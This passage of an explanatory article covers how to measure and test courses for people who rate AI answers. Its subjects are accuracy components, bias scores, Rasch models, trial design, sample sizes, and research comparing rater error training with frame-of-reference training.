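| Stereotype accuracy | How far each dimension's average lies above or below the overall average | Mean over dimensions of [(ȳ_i − ȳ) − (x̄_i − x̄)]² | 0.25 |
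| Differential accuracy | The particular strengths and weaknesses of each answer | Mean over all scores of (y′ − x′)², where y′ = y − ȳ_o − ȳ_i + ȳ and x′ = x − x̄_o − x̄_i + x̄ | 0.25 |

The four components add up to 2.50, the rater's average squared error. A lower figure is better for every component, despite the names of the last two. This rater is a point too generous on average, and gives answers A and B the same average score although B deserves two points more.

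Dickinson (1986) relates the components to decisions about staff in *Performance Ratings*, a paper for the US Air Force. An employer choosing someone to promote needs low differential elevation, because the decision depends on the order of the candidates. Feedback to one employee depends on differential accuracy, which Dickinson considers the most important of the four. By the same reasoning, a developer choosing between two models should look at differential elevation, and a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a particular answer should look at differential accuracy.

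Separating the components also shows when a course has only given raters reference points on the scale. Cronbach cites an experiment by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 with the actual pass rates, and the poorest judges' estimates correlated 0.56. After the judges learned the difficulty of a few items, the correlations rose to 0.77 for the best judges and 0.73 for the poorest, who now matched the best judges' initial result.

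Cronbach also argued that judges with weak evidence should keep their ratings close together. Suppose a teacher estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16. The estimates have the right class average and correlate 0.40 with the true scores. If the teacher spreads them as widely as the true scores, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 17.5 points. Giving every pupil the class average would reduce it to 16, and the best spread, a standard deviation of 6.4, would reduce it to 14.7. So a course that urges raters to use the whole scale could increase their squared error without changing how they rank the answers.

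The components are calculated from squared errors, which hide whether a rater is too harsh or too generous, and *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* reports that the components often obscured patterns in the ratings. Many experiments also use few cases. In *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance*, 44 students rated four lecturers. Dickinson notes that most such studies used four to eight people on video, too few to represent the variety of real performance. Researchers can collect AI answers far more cheaply than filmed performances, so studies of people who rate AI answers can use more cases.

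### Measuring a targeted bias with matched pairs

To measure the bias that a course targets, researchers can use pairs of answers that have the same content and differ only in the biasing feature, such as a confident tone. A group's bias score is then:

B = share accepted with the feature − share accepted without it

The effect of training is the difference between the groups' bias scores, B_trained − B_untrained. If untrained raters accept 70% of confident versions and 55% of neutral ones, their bias score is 15 points. If trained raters accept 65% and 60%, their score is 5 points, so training reduced bias by 10 points. When raters see both versions side by side and must pick one, the bias score is the share who pick the confident version minus 50%.

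The score can be negative. If trained raters accept 50% of confident answers and 65% of neutral ones, their score is −15, so the course has replaced one bias with an opposite bias of the same size. An average of zero can also hide opposite biases in two halves of the group, which is a reason to report each rater's score.

Raters who become harsher overall can appear less biased. Suppose the trained raters accept only 20% of confident answers and 10% of neutral ones. Their bias score is the 10-point difference, a third lower than before. On the z scale used for d′, however, the gap between the two versions has grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44. Raters who reject everything even have a bias score of zero. Researchers should therefore also report acceptance rates, separately for correct and false answers.

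It is hard to make pairs that differ only in the feature being tested for bias. Dickinson suggests filming actors whose performances deserve identical ratings but who differ in age, sex or race. With text, a change of tone can also change the content, as it did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, so someone must check that both versions contain the same claims. Giving the two versions to different raters, or to the same raters weeks apart, also helps prevent anyone from recognising the pair.

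### Harsh raters and drifting standards

Some raters give lower scores than others to the same work. Psychologists call this severity, and its opposite leniency. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also describe centrality, the habit of using only the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad answers look alike. Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time, such as growing stricter over a week.

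Severity can distort comparisons when raters score different answers. If the harshest raters happen to score most of one model's answers, that model will look worse than it is. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_k

The left side gives the odds that rater *j* gives answer *n* a score of *k* on dimension *i* rather than the next score down. On the right, θ is the answer's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how hard it is to move up to score *k*. If a lenient rater choosing between a 4 and a 5 is equally likely to give either, a rater who is one unit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, will give the 5 about 27% of the time.

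To estimate the effect of training, a researcher can replace ρ_j with ρ_j + βT_j + ηt. T is 1 for trained raters and 0 for naive ones, so β is the average change in severity associated with training. The ηt term lets severity drift with time, *t*. Without it, drift can be mistaken for a training effect if the trained group rates later. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), commonly used models assume that a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order of the work. A researcher can check for drift more simply by including the same few answers at the start and end of a project and comparing their scores, although raters may remember the answers.

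None of this works unless the raters score some of the same answers. If trained raters score one set and naive raters another, the model can't separate harsher raters from worse answers. Fitting the model separately to each group, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does for human and AI raters of summaries, produces two scales with no common zero point. Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared human and AI raters of hate speech by fixing the comments' scores at values estimated from human ratings. An experiment on training could fix the answers' scores in the same way, or fit the model to both groups together.

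Adjusting for rater severity can change which AI system ranks first. In the OpenAI data, a model called T5 ranked first on raw averages. After adjustment, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and summaries written by people. They call this a proof of concept. The new ranking is less secure because they had to fit the statistical model to each system separately after a joint version did not work. The data do show that raters can still differ in severity after training.

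Rasch models can reveal faults in a rating scale that agreement statistics miss. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate comments on several five-point scales, including one for violence. The estimated steps (τ) on that scale came out in the wrong order, so moving to a more extreme response was sometimes easier than the move before it. Krippendorff's alpha was still a respectable 0.76. Human raters had the same trouble with the genocide scale in the original dataset, which was then reduced from five responses to two. More rater training would have been the wrong remedy because the fault was in the scale's design.

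Researchers can use the same family of models to measure bias by adding a term for each combination of rater and answer type. These terms show whether a rater is harsher on one type than on others. Sachdeva and Boudol used this method and found that AI raters' severity depended on the group a comment targeted.

Generalisability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources, much as the ICC does. For example, differences between answers might account for 30% of the variation in naive raters' scores, differences in raters' severity for 20%, and everything else for 50%. If the figures for trained raters are 50%, 10% and 40%, the course has made scores depend more on the answer and less on who rated it. The scores may still be inaccurate, because if the course taught everyone to reward references, answers with references would score consistently higher and the analysis would count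 that shared mistake as a difference between answers.

### Where do the reference labels come from?

Percentage correct, d′, the Brier score and Cronbach's components depend on reference labels. Dickinson lists several sources for these labels, including averaged expert ratings, supervisors' judgements and objective records. For *OMANISHA*, a dataset of misogynistic text in Bengali, annotators labelled each item and a subject expert settled disagreements. Geijer and colleagues warn that labels a group agrees on in discussion may mostly reflect the opinion of its most experienced member.

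Researchers can also decide the right answer in advance and create material to match it. For *Individual differences correlates of accuracy in evaluating others' performance effectiveness*, they wrote 16 scripts of people doing a job at preset levels of skill, filmed actors performing them, and had experts rate the films. Then 146 students rated the same performances. AI researchers can similarly plant errors in otherwise sound answers, so that they know about at least those errors, though planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own.

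Random mistakes in the labels make training look less effective than it is. Suppose a course raises true accuracy from 60% to 80%, but one label in ten is wrong. Measured accuracy will rise only from 58% to 74%, because raters lose credit for some correct verdicts and gain it for some wrong ones.

Mistakes that the labels share with the course are worse, because they can make training appear to have an effect when it has none. In the earlier example of 100 answers where references were a poor guide to quality, the experts who wrote the course might believe in the rule about references and also supply the labels. An untrained rater who is right on 70 answers, with errors unrelated to references, would then match about 54 of the labels. After learning the rule, the same rater would match all 100 labels but be right on only 60 answers. Measured accuracy would rise from 54% to 100%, even though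 the course had lowered true accuracy from 70% to 60%.

A fair test needs labels from people who neither wrote nor took the course and who don't know which raters were trained. Labels that don't rest on opinion, such as whether a program runs or a cited paper exists, are even better. If the experts who write the labels disagree, researchers should publish how often, because trainees can't be expected to agree with the experts more than the experts agree with one another.

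The objection is weaker when the developer's own policy is the standard. If a company decides that its chatbot must not give dosage advice, the people who wrote that policy are the right ones to judge whether an answer breaks it. Comparing trainees' ratings with theirs then measures how well the trainees learned the policy, but not whether the policy is good.

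## How can trained raters be compared fairly with untrained ones?

Trained raters can outscore untrained ones even if their course taught them nothing. They may have been better judges to begin with, may have seen similar items before, or may try harder because someone has taken an interest in them. Researchers rule out these explanations mainly by choosing the right comparison group.

Much of the guidance on comparing trained and untrained people fairly comes from research on therapy and on "brain training", exercises meant to sharpen memory or attention. Green, Bavelier and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Methodological Standards in Behavioral Interventions for Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that most of the methodological issues arise in any field that tries to change behaviour. Their reasoning also applies to raters, though the effects may differ in size. They compare "Does brain training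 work?" to "Do drugs work?", since the answer depends on the drug, the dose and the disease. "Does rater training work?" is also too vague to answer without specifying the course, the raters and the outcome.

### Testing one group before and after a course

The simplest design is to test a group, train it and test it again. Newman, Brodsky and colleagues (2016), in *Frame-of-Reference Training*, had 21 Harvard Medical School teachers, all new to rating their colleagues' teaching, score a recorded lecture before taking a course in frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard through defined dimensions, example cases, practice and feedback.

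If raters score higher on a test after training than before it, they may have learned from the course or simply from taking the test once. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy*, gave 99 students a quiz before and after their session, asking them to match 23 descriptions of behaviour to the dimensions they would later rate. Students who took frame-of-reference training improved from 15.9 right answers to 19.8, while those in the no-training group improved from 16.1 to 18.8. If the researchers had tested only the trained students, they might have credited the course with the whole 3.9-point gain, although the other group gained 2.7 points without it. The no-training group did get basic instructions and a demonstration video, so taking the quiz twice may not explain its whole gain.

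Regression to the mean produces a larger false gain when a company trains only its worst performers. Suppose every rater has a true accuracy of 60% and judges 50 items. Their scores will vary by luck, and the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 51%. If the company sends that quarter on a useless course and tests them again, they will average about 60%, an apparent gain of nine points.

*Computer-Based Cognitive Training for Executive Functions after Stroke* cites an analysis of attention training in which studies without control groups always found larger effects than studies with them. The exaggeration may be smaller for raters because, unlike patients, they can't improve by recovering from an illness. A before-and-after test without a control group is still a sensible way to find out whether people can follow a new course. Green and colleagues accept that such feasibility studies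 need different methods from studies of whether a course works.

### Comparing experts with crowd workers

Suppose physicians pick the correct medical answer from a pair 80% of the time and crowd workers do so 60% of the time. The physicians know more medicine, entered a profession that selects for careful reading, and may earn more for the rating work. Even if they also took a rating course, any of these differences could explain the 20-point gap. The comparison is weaker still if other physicians supplied the reference labels, because they may make the same mistakes.

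A researcher can test the course by assigning it at random within each profession. Suppose trained physicians then score 81% and untrained ones 80%, while trained crowd workers score 66% and untrained ones 60%. The course added one point for physicians and six for crowd workers. The gap between the professions matters to a developer deciding whom to hire, but it is not part of this calculation.

*Estimating the impact of third-party evaluator training and characteristics* (1996) also examined training and personal characteristics as separate influences. In that experiment, 81 graduate students scored an organisation's written self-assessment, a task closer to auditing than those in most rating experiments.

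Selection can also happen inside a course. Organisations that mark essays typically require new markers to pass a test before marking real essays. Suppose half the recruits are right 70% of the time, the other half are right 50% of the time, and the course teaches them nothing. If the test removes the weaker half, the remaining raters will average 70%, while an untrained group with the original mix will average 60%. That difference comes entirely from selection, which may still be worth the money. A fair analysis of the training therefore includes everyone the researchers assigned to the course, even those who failed or left.

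### Random assignment to a course or to nothing

Random assignment gives every rater the same chance of taking the course. Both groups should then start with similar ability, knowledge and motivation, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Since both groups take the same tests, practice and regression to the mean should affect them equally. According to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, an untreated group also accounts for the effect of feeling observed. It doesn't account for the effect of expecting to benefit, and comparisons with an untreated group tend to produce larger effects than more demanding comparisons do.

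Trained raters may do better than untrained ones for reasons other than the content of the course. Cesare and Dickinson randomly assigned students to groups and had them rate seven videotaped employees on a five-point scale the next day. On average, the no-training group's scores were 0.43 points higher than experts' scores, while the frame-of-reference group's were only 0.18 points higher. But the trained students had spent at least three and a half hours with the experimenter, compared with 30 minutes for students in the basic control condition. The trained students may have learned from the definitions and examples, become more familiar with the task, or taken it more seriously because they had received more attention. They also rated the trainer as more knowledgeable than the control group did, which hints that the two groups expected different things from their sessions.

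A waiting-list design, in which the control group takes the course after the trial, can bias the result in either direction. *Stress management training for managers in small and medium-sized enterprises (KMU-GO)* points out that managers in the trained group may have felt better simply because they had received something. The managers on the waiting list had also signed up to improve, and looking forward to the course may have helped them. Raters waiting for a course might similarly start paying more attention beforehand or put off the effort until it starts.

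Courses about bias make it especially easy for raters to guess what the experimenter wants. A rater who has just spent an hour hearing that confident answers can be wrong will notice the confident answers in the test and know which verdict the trainer wants. The rater may give that verdict in the test and then return to old habits at work. Researchers can check for this by mixing test items into ordinary work, after telling raters beforehand that some items will be tests but not which ones.

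### Random assignment to an active control

In a trial with an active control, the comparison group takes a different course with equal time and practice but without the component being tested. This controls for extra hours and familiarity, but it controls for motivation and expectation only if both groups believe equally that their course will help them on the test. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* calls the failure to match expectations between groups a fundamental design flaw and finds that almost no psychological interventions avoid it.

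*Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* criticises two studies that compared brain training with lessons in software such as Microsoft Excel. Both groups learned something, but people who have studied spreadsheets have little reason to expect to do better on a test of mental ability. Teaching raters to use the rating software would be an equally poor control for a course in judging answers.

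Expectations may affect scores even when everyone does the same exercise. George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* describes an experiment in which people answered one of two recruitment flyers and then did identical training. Only those who had answered the flyer about "brain training" improved. But participants chose which flyer to answer, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

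Fuhr and Werle (2018), in *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, used random assignment to separate the effects of a course's content from the effects of beliefs about it. They gave 103 people a 20-minute recording of either mental training or a philosophy lecture, and varied what they told people about the recording in both groups. Researchers can then compare people who heard the same recording with different descriptions, and people who heard different recordings with the same description. Rater trainers could vary the description of a course in the same way, if they told participants afterwards.

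A simpler precaution is to ask raters how much they expect to improve and, at the end, which group they thought they were in. In *Cognitive Flexibility Training*, a trial with older adults, most participants believed they were receiving the experimental training, and the researchers suspected that this belief had made people try harder on the final tests. Such questions can help reveal expectation effects but don't remove them, and Green and colleagues say the field does not yet know the best way to assess expectations.

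Active controls can also hide a real effect if the control course is useful too. According to the stroke review, this may have happened in two of the studies it covers, and it recommends including both an active control and an untreated group. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, randomly assigned 66 essay raters to study alone or with others. That design can show which form of training is better, but if the two groups score the same, it can't show whether both courses work or neither does.

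### Testing lecture, practice and feedback separately

A typical rater course combines a lecture, practice ratings and feedback on those ratings. In a dismantling design, researchers give different groups different combinations to find out which parts help. Feedback needs practice ratings to comment on, so there are six sensible combinations. The accuracy figures below are invented:

| | No practice | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
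|---|---|---|---|
| No lecture | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Lecture | 61% | 63% | 68% |

The lecture adds one point in every version of the course that includes it, practice adds two and feedback adds five. A company that compared only the full course with no training would find a gain of eight points but wouldn't know how much each part contributed, and it might hire a better lecturer even though the lecture contributed least.

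In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) studied frame-of-reference training and found that repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and that feedback on the practice increased the gain. The training content brought raters into closer agreement with one another but made them no more accurate than a rigorously designed control group. They argue that earlier studies compared trained raters with control groups that were too weak.

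In her 2000 master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, Andrea Sinclair tried to isolate the effect of feedback. Some of her raters took frame-of-reference training, which discusses one employee at a time across all the dimensions. Others took rater variability training, which discusses one dimension at a time across all the employees, so that raters learn to tell employees apart. Another group received numerical scores for the accuracy of its practice ratings, but its lecture included no advice on how to rate better. That group improved on some types of accuracy.

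Sinclair had reasoned that such an improvement would mean that feedback, not the lecture, was largely responsible for the gains from training. That doesn't quite follow, because the lecture might still add something to feedback. Comparing the full course with feedback alone would show whether it does. McCusker and Hauenstein's result makes Sinclair's interpretation more plausible, at least for accuracy.

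Cesare and Dickinson found almost the opposite. Their students rated more accurately after frame-of-reference training, but practice made no overall difference to the ratings. Two features of the experiment weaken the conflict. The control group practised without feedback while trained students practised with it, so the average effect of "practice" mixes two treatments. Each of the nine combinations of course and practice also had only 11 people. Practice did improve students' recognition of which behaviours had occurred in a video (d′ was 1.14 after one round and 1.36 after three). McCusker and Hauenstein's stricter control makes theirs the better test of what a lecture adds. But all three experiments had raters judge people's performance, and a lecture may matter more when raters have never heard of the fault they are meant to find, such as an invented citation.

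Feedback can also teach raters how common flaws are in the practice set instead of how to recognize them. If 80% of the practice answers are flawed, raters may learn to flag more answers, good or bad. Researchers should therefore use different proportions of flawed answers in the practice and test sets, or separately report discrimination (how well raters tell flawed answers from good ones) and response bias (how inclined they are to flag any answer).

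### What should the test contain?

Test items should differ from the training items in topic, wording and source. If a course uses medical answers from one chatbot, raters may score well on similar answers just by recognizing that chatbot's patterns. Testing them on legal answers from another chatbot shows whether what they learned applies more widely.

The items should also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Sinclair noted that an earlier comparison of training courses had asked people to rate a good, an average and a poor performer, whom almost anyone could tell apart. She used five levels of performance instead, and the raters who had learned to compare employees ranked them most accurately.

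Some items must lack the bias that the course targets, and in others the bias must point to the right answer. Otherwise a rater who has swapped one bias for its opposite will look like a success. Here are four invented groups of raters, each choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one:

| Share of correct choices | Untrained | Bias removed | Overcorrected | Better judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
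| Only the wrong answer sounds confident | 50% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Only the correct answer sounds confident | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Both sound equally confident | 60% | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | 65% |

A test that used only the first kind of pair would rank the overcorrected raters highest, although they are no more accurate overall than the untrained raters. The raters whose bias the course removed are no more accurate overall either, but a developer should still prefer them to the untrained raters, who share a preference for confident answers that a reward model would learn.

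Researchers should fix the main outcome, the comparison and the analysis before they see any results. If the course does nothing, a trial that tests accuracy, agreement, bias, speed and confidence, each at the 5% level, has about a 23% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the five measures are independent. People who score raters' written explanations or supply reference labels shouldn't know which raters took the course. A later test with new items shows whether the effect lasts beyond the day of the course.

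### How many raters and items does a trial need?

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of a false positive if the course does nothing. For independent judgements, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

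With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, each group needs about 1,470 judgements. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power.

But 20 judgements by one rater provide less information than 20 judgements by different people, because a good rater tends to be right on many of them. If each rater judges *m* items and judgements by the same rater correlate at *r*, the researcher must multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 items and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the trial needs about 2,870 judgements, or about 145 raters, in each group. Even this small correlation corresponds to raters whose true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

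Having each rater judge more items reduces the number of raters needed, but only up to a point. With 100 items each, the trial still needs about 88 raters per group, and no number of items would bring that below about 74. Larger gains take far fewer raters to detect. A rise from 60% to 70% would take about 35 per group at 20 items each. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomised 47 surgeons to training or no training. A trial with 47 people rating AI outputs, at 20 items each, would detect a true five-point gain only about one time in five.

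This calculation leaves out the luck of the items. A course may help greatly with some answers and do harm with others. Suppose its effect varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone judges the same 20 items, the trial has at most about a 32% chance of detecting an average gain of five points, even with a million raters. The remedy is to draw each rater's items from a larger pool and to analyse raters and items as samples:

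log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁T_j + u_j + v_i + w_iT_j

P is the chance that rater *j* judges item *i* correctly, and T is 1 for trained raters and 0 for untrained ones. The term u accounts for some raters being better than others, v for some items being easier, and w for training helping more on some items than on others. β₁ is the average effect of training. If people took the course in groups, as Cesare and Dickinson's students did, the analysis also needs a term for the group, because a single discussion could affect everyone in it.

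A second trial should use new items as well as new raters. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this so that the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original items, and adds that the new set must often be larger. The result may also depend on the trainer. *Beyond Rating Accuracy* notes a lack of meaningful comparisons between trainers, settings, materials and course lengths, so training that works with one gifted teacher may not work with another.

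### A trial of a course on confident tone

A developer could use the following protocol to test reasonably well whether a 90-minute online course can teach preference raters to discount a confident tone.

1. **Raters.** The researchers recruit 880 people from the pool that normally does the work, give them a short baseline test and assign them at random to four groups of 220.

2. **Courses.** The first group learns how tone can mislead, then practises on 40 pairs of answers with feedback. The second, the active control, practises on the same pairs and learns which answers were correct, but its lesson and feedback concern completeness instead of tone. The third group reads only the usual instructions. The fourth also reads one sentence warning that a confident answer may be wrong. The researchers describe both courses to trainees as "training in judging answers" and ask how much they expect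 to improve.

3. **Test pairs.** Writers prepare 240 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer to a question that has a checkable fact as its answer. The two answers are equally complete, so the control lesson should give no direct help. In 80 pairs only the wrong answer sounds confident, in 80 only the correct one does, and in 80 both sound alike. The topics and the confident phrases are new to the trainees. Checkers who don't know the raters' groups confirm the labels, and make sure that no change of tone has altered a claim.

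4. **Testing.** Each rater judges 24 pairs, eight of each kind, on the day of the course and another 24 four weeks later. The researchers place the later pairs among ordinary work and record the time spent on each. If trained raters are more accurate only because they take twice as long, an instruction to slow down might do as well.

5. **Main comparison.** Before the trial, the researchers name accuracy after four weeks as the main outcome, and the tone course against the active control as the main comparison. With the assumptions used above, about 187 raters per group must finish, so 220 allows for 15% to drop out. Bias towards confident answers is the second outcome. The group that read only the instructions shows what the whole course adds, and the group that read the warning shows whether one sentence would have been enough.

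6. **Decision.** If accuracy rises, the lesson on tone has made people better judges. If only the bias shrinks, the developer can still adopt the course, provided that the results rule out a loss of five points in accuracy, which a trial of this size can do about 80% of the time when the true change is zero. If raters start to favour hesitant answers, the trainers rewrite the lesson and test it on new raters and new pairs.

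## Does removing a rating error make ratings more accurate?

Removing a rating error usually doesn't make ratings more accurate, according to research on workplace appraisal, in which managers score their employees' performance. For decades trainers taught managers to avoid common rating errors, assuming that fewer errors meant more accurate ratings. When psychologists eventually compared trained raters' scores with reference scores, they found that the training had made the errors rarer but had generally not improved accuracy, and had sometimes reduced it. Courses that taught raters what good and bad work looked like did more to improve accuracy.

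Nobody in these experiments judged AI output, but an annotator who scores a chatbot's answer for factual accuracy, clarity and tone does much the same job as a manager who scores an employee on several qualities.

### Halo and leniency

Halo is the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence every separate score. For example, a manager who likes an employee's manner may also give high marks for punctuality and technical skill. Leniency is the tendency to score everyone too generously.

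Researchers usually measured halo by how little a rater's scores for one employee varied across qualities, and leniency by how high a rater's average was. Because neither measure needs a reference score, both were easy to use but also easy to misinterpret. An accurate rater will appear to show halo if an employee really is good at everything, and will appear lenient if a company hires carefully and loses its weakest staff. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, traces both objections to papers from 1980 and 1981, some sixty years after psychologists began to write about halo.

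Researchers also disagreed about how to calculate these errors. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from three journals and found inconsistent definitions, measures and methods. Two training courses that "reduced halo" may therefore have changed different things.

### What happens in rater error training?

In 1975 Latham, Wexley and Pursell, in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, tested a workshop that later trainers copied. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, printed the full script of a 90-minute version for students:

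1. The trainer introduces a five-minute video of a manager talking to a difficult subordinate, and tells the group that this manager is very good at such interviews. The remark is a trap. On a seven-point scale, experts gave the manager more than 5.5 for resolving conflict, but only 3.3 for structuring the interview and 3.7 for building rapport.

2. Trainees score the manager on five qualities, and the trainer writes everyone's scores on a flipchart.

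3. The trainer looks for people who gave high scores throughout and asks them why. Some say that they relied on the trainer's remark or on one or two things the manager did. The trainer then explains halo, and the group discusses how to avoid it.

4. The trainer also points out scores that cluster in the middle of the scale, an error known as central tendency.

5. The group watches and scores a second manager, who performs badly. The trainer asks whether anyone judged this manager by comparison with the first, and explains contrast effects and leniency.

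6. The trainer reminds everyone to keep these errors in mind when they score the test videos.

The trainer has the experts' scores but never reads them out, so trainees learn which patterns of scores look suspicious without learning which scores were right.

Such courses did not always reduce even the errors they targeted. In her review of earlier work, Pulakos notes that a short lecture on halo worked with managers, but similar lectures did not work with students. Discussion groups reduced leniency in one experiment but did not reduce halo in another. The workshop had the most consistent record. Latham and colleagues randomly assigned 60 managers in a large corporation to the workshop, a group discussion or no training, and tested them six months later. The workshop reduced errors more than the discussion did, although managers who make fewer recognised errors may still give the wrong scores.

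### Errors fell, but accuracy did not rise

According to Stamoulis, only three published experiments on rater error training had measured accuracy before 1981. Walter Borman ran the first in 1975. He gave 90 managers a lecture on halo and advised them not to cluster their scores. Halo fell, but validity, measured as the correlation between the managers' scores and reference scores, did not clearly improve. The reference scores were weak because Borman took them from ratings the same managers had made before the lecture.

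Borman's second experiment, *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), had a firmer standard for accuracy. He randomly assigned 123 students to training or no training and to one of five rating forms. The students watched actors perform two jobs from scripts written to show particular levels of skill, and Borman compared their scores with experts' averages. Training reduced halo, though more in one job than in the other, but did not improve accuracy.

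In 1980, John Bernardin and Earl Pence reported that their error training reduced halo and leniency but left trained students' scores further from the reference scores than untrained students' scores. Jerry Hedge and Michael Kavanagh later found a similar loss of accuracy among university supervisors, measured by the correlation between the raters' scores and the reference scores.

Raters who showed more halo were sometimes more accurate. Pulakos cites William Cooper's 1981 summary of four studies, in which halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variation. That corresponds to a positive correlation of only about 0.28, but if halo were purely an error, the correlation should have been negative.

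### How raters "correct" a true pattern

Bernardin and Pence argued that trainees had learned a new response set, a habit of giving a certain pattern of scores regardless of what they are judging. Raters warned about leniency give lower scores, and those warned about halo give the same person more varied scores. Either change makes a rater look better on the usual error measures, even if the rater has learned nothing about the work.

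Here is an invented example in which good answers also tend to be clear. A rater scores four answers out of seven, first for facts and then for clarity:

| | Reference scores | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 5 |
| Answer B | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Answer C | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Answer D | 6, 5 | 6, 6 | 6, 3 |
| Correlation between facts and clarity | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
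| Average distance from the reference scores | – | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Before the course, the rater showed some halo, giving each answer the same score for both qualities. After the course, the rater always recognized which quality deserved the higher score, but set the two scores too far apart. Halo almost vanished by the usual measure, along with a real correlation between the qualities, and the average error grew by half.

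Training raters to be less lenient can similarly make their ratings less accurate. If a team's true average is 5.5 on a 7-point scale and the rater gives it 5.5, a course that persuades the rater to aim for the midpoint of 4 will introduce an error of 1.5 points.

Trainees may also want to please the trainer. Stamoulis cites Bernardin and Ronald Buckley's warning that the purpose of error training is especially obvious to participants.

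### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative. As Stamoulis describes their proposal, it runs as follows:

1. The organisation identifies raters whose standards differ from its own.

2. These raters read a job description and discuss which duties and qualifications matter.

3. They read three short accounts of someone doing the job. Workers and supervisors have previously scored the accounts, and their scores mark one performance as outstanding, one as average and one as unsatisfactory.

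4. The raters score each account on a form that describes behaviour at different levels of performance, and write down their reasons.

5. The trainer gives them the correct scores and explains the reason for each.

6. The group discusses where the raters' scores differed from the correct ones.

Error training and frame-of-reference training can both include videos, practice and discussion, but they give raters different feedback. In error training, the trainer tells a rater who gives three 6s that the scores look too similar. In frame-of-reference training, the trainer might tell the same rater that all three scores are correct, or that the second should be a 3 because the manager never stated the purpose of the meeting.

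Most researchers trained every rater without first identifying those with unusual standards. Stamoulis tested whether this mattered by comparing raters with unusual standards to raters who already shared the common standard. If the training works by correcting unusual standards, the first group should have improved more. Frame-of-reference training did improve accuracy, including three of Cronbach's four components, but Stamoulis did not find the expected difference between the groups. This evidence gives developers little reason to reserve such training for the annotators who disagree most with their colleagues.

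### Pulakos compares the two courses

Elaine Pulakos, then at Michigan State University, randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27. One group took the error training described above. Another took "rater accuracy training", which closely resembled frame-of-reference training. In this course, the trainer explained the five qualities, described high, average and low performance on each, and gave the trainees feedback on their practice scores. The third group took a course combining both kinds of training, and the fourth had no training. Each course lasted about 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos.

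The students then scored six more managers on video. The reference scores came from fourteen experts who had studied the scripts as well as watched the performances. Pulakos measured accuracy by the average distance from the experts' scores and by the correlation with them. The table below shows her transformed correlations converted back to the ordinary scale.

| | No training | Error training | Accuracy training | Both |
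|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from experts (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Correlation with experts (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Spread of each manager's scores (higher means less halo) | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Average leniency, in points | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Raters who took error training showed the least halo by this measure. Those who took accuracy training showed the most, but their ratings were the most accurate. Error training did not remove leniency, but accuracy training did, even though its trainer never warned raters against it.

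Error training improved the correlation between students' scores and the experts' scores, so these students ranked the managers on each quality better than untrained students did. The distance between their scores and the experts' also fell slightly, but that could easily have been chance. Better ranking may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better, but a developer who passes every answer that scores above 4 also needs the scores to be at the right level.

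On a second measure of halo, Pulakos compared the correlations among each student's scores with those among the experts' scores. Untrained students' correlations were much too high, but those of students with error training were close to the experts', so the trained students had not simply scattered their scores too widely, as the rater in the invented example did. Even so, their individual scores were about as far from the experts' as before, so matching the experts' overall pattern of scores is evidently much easier than matching the scores themselves.

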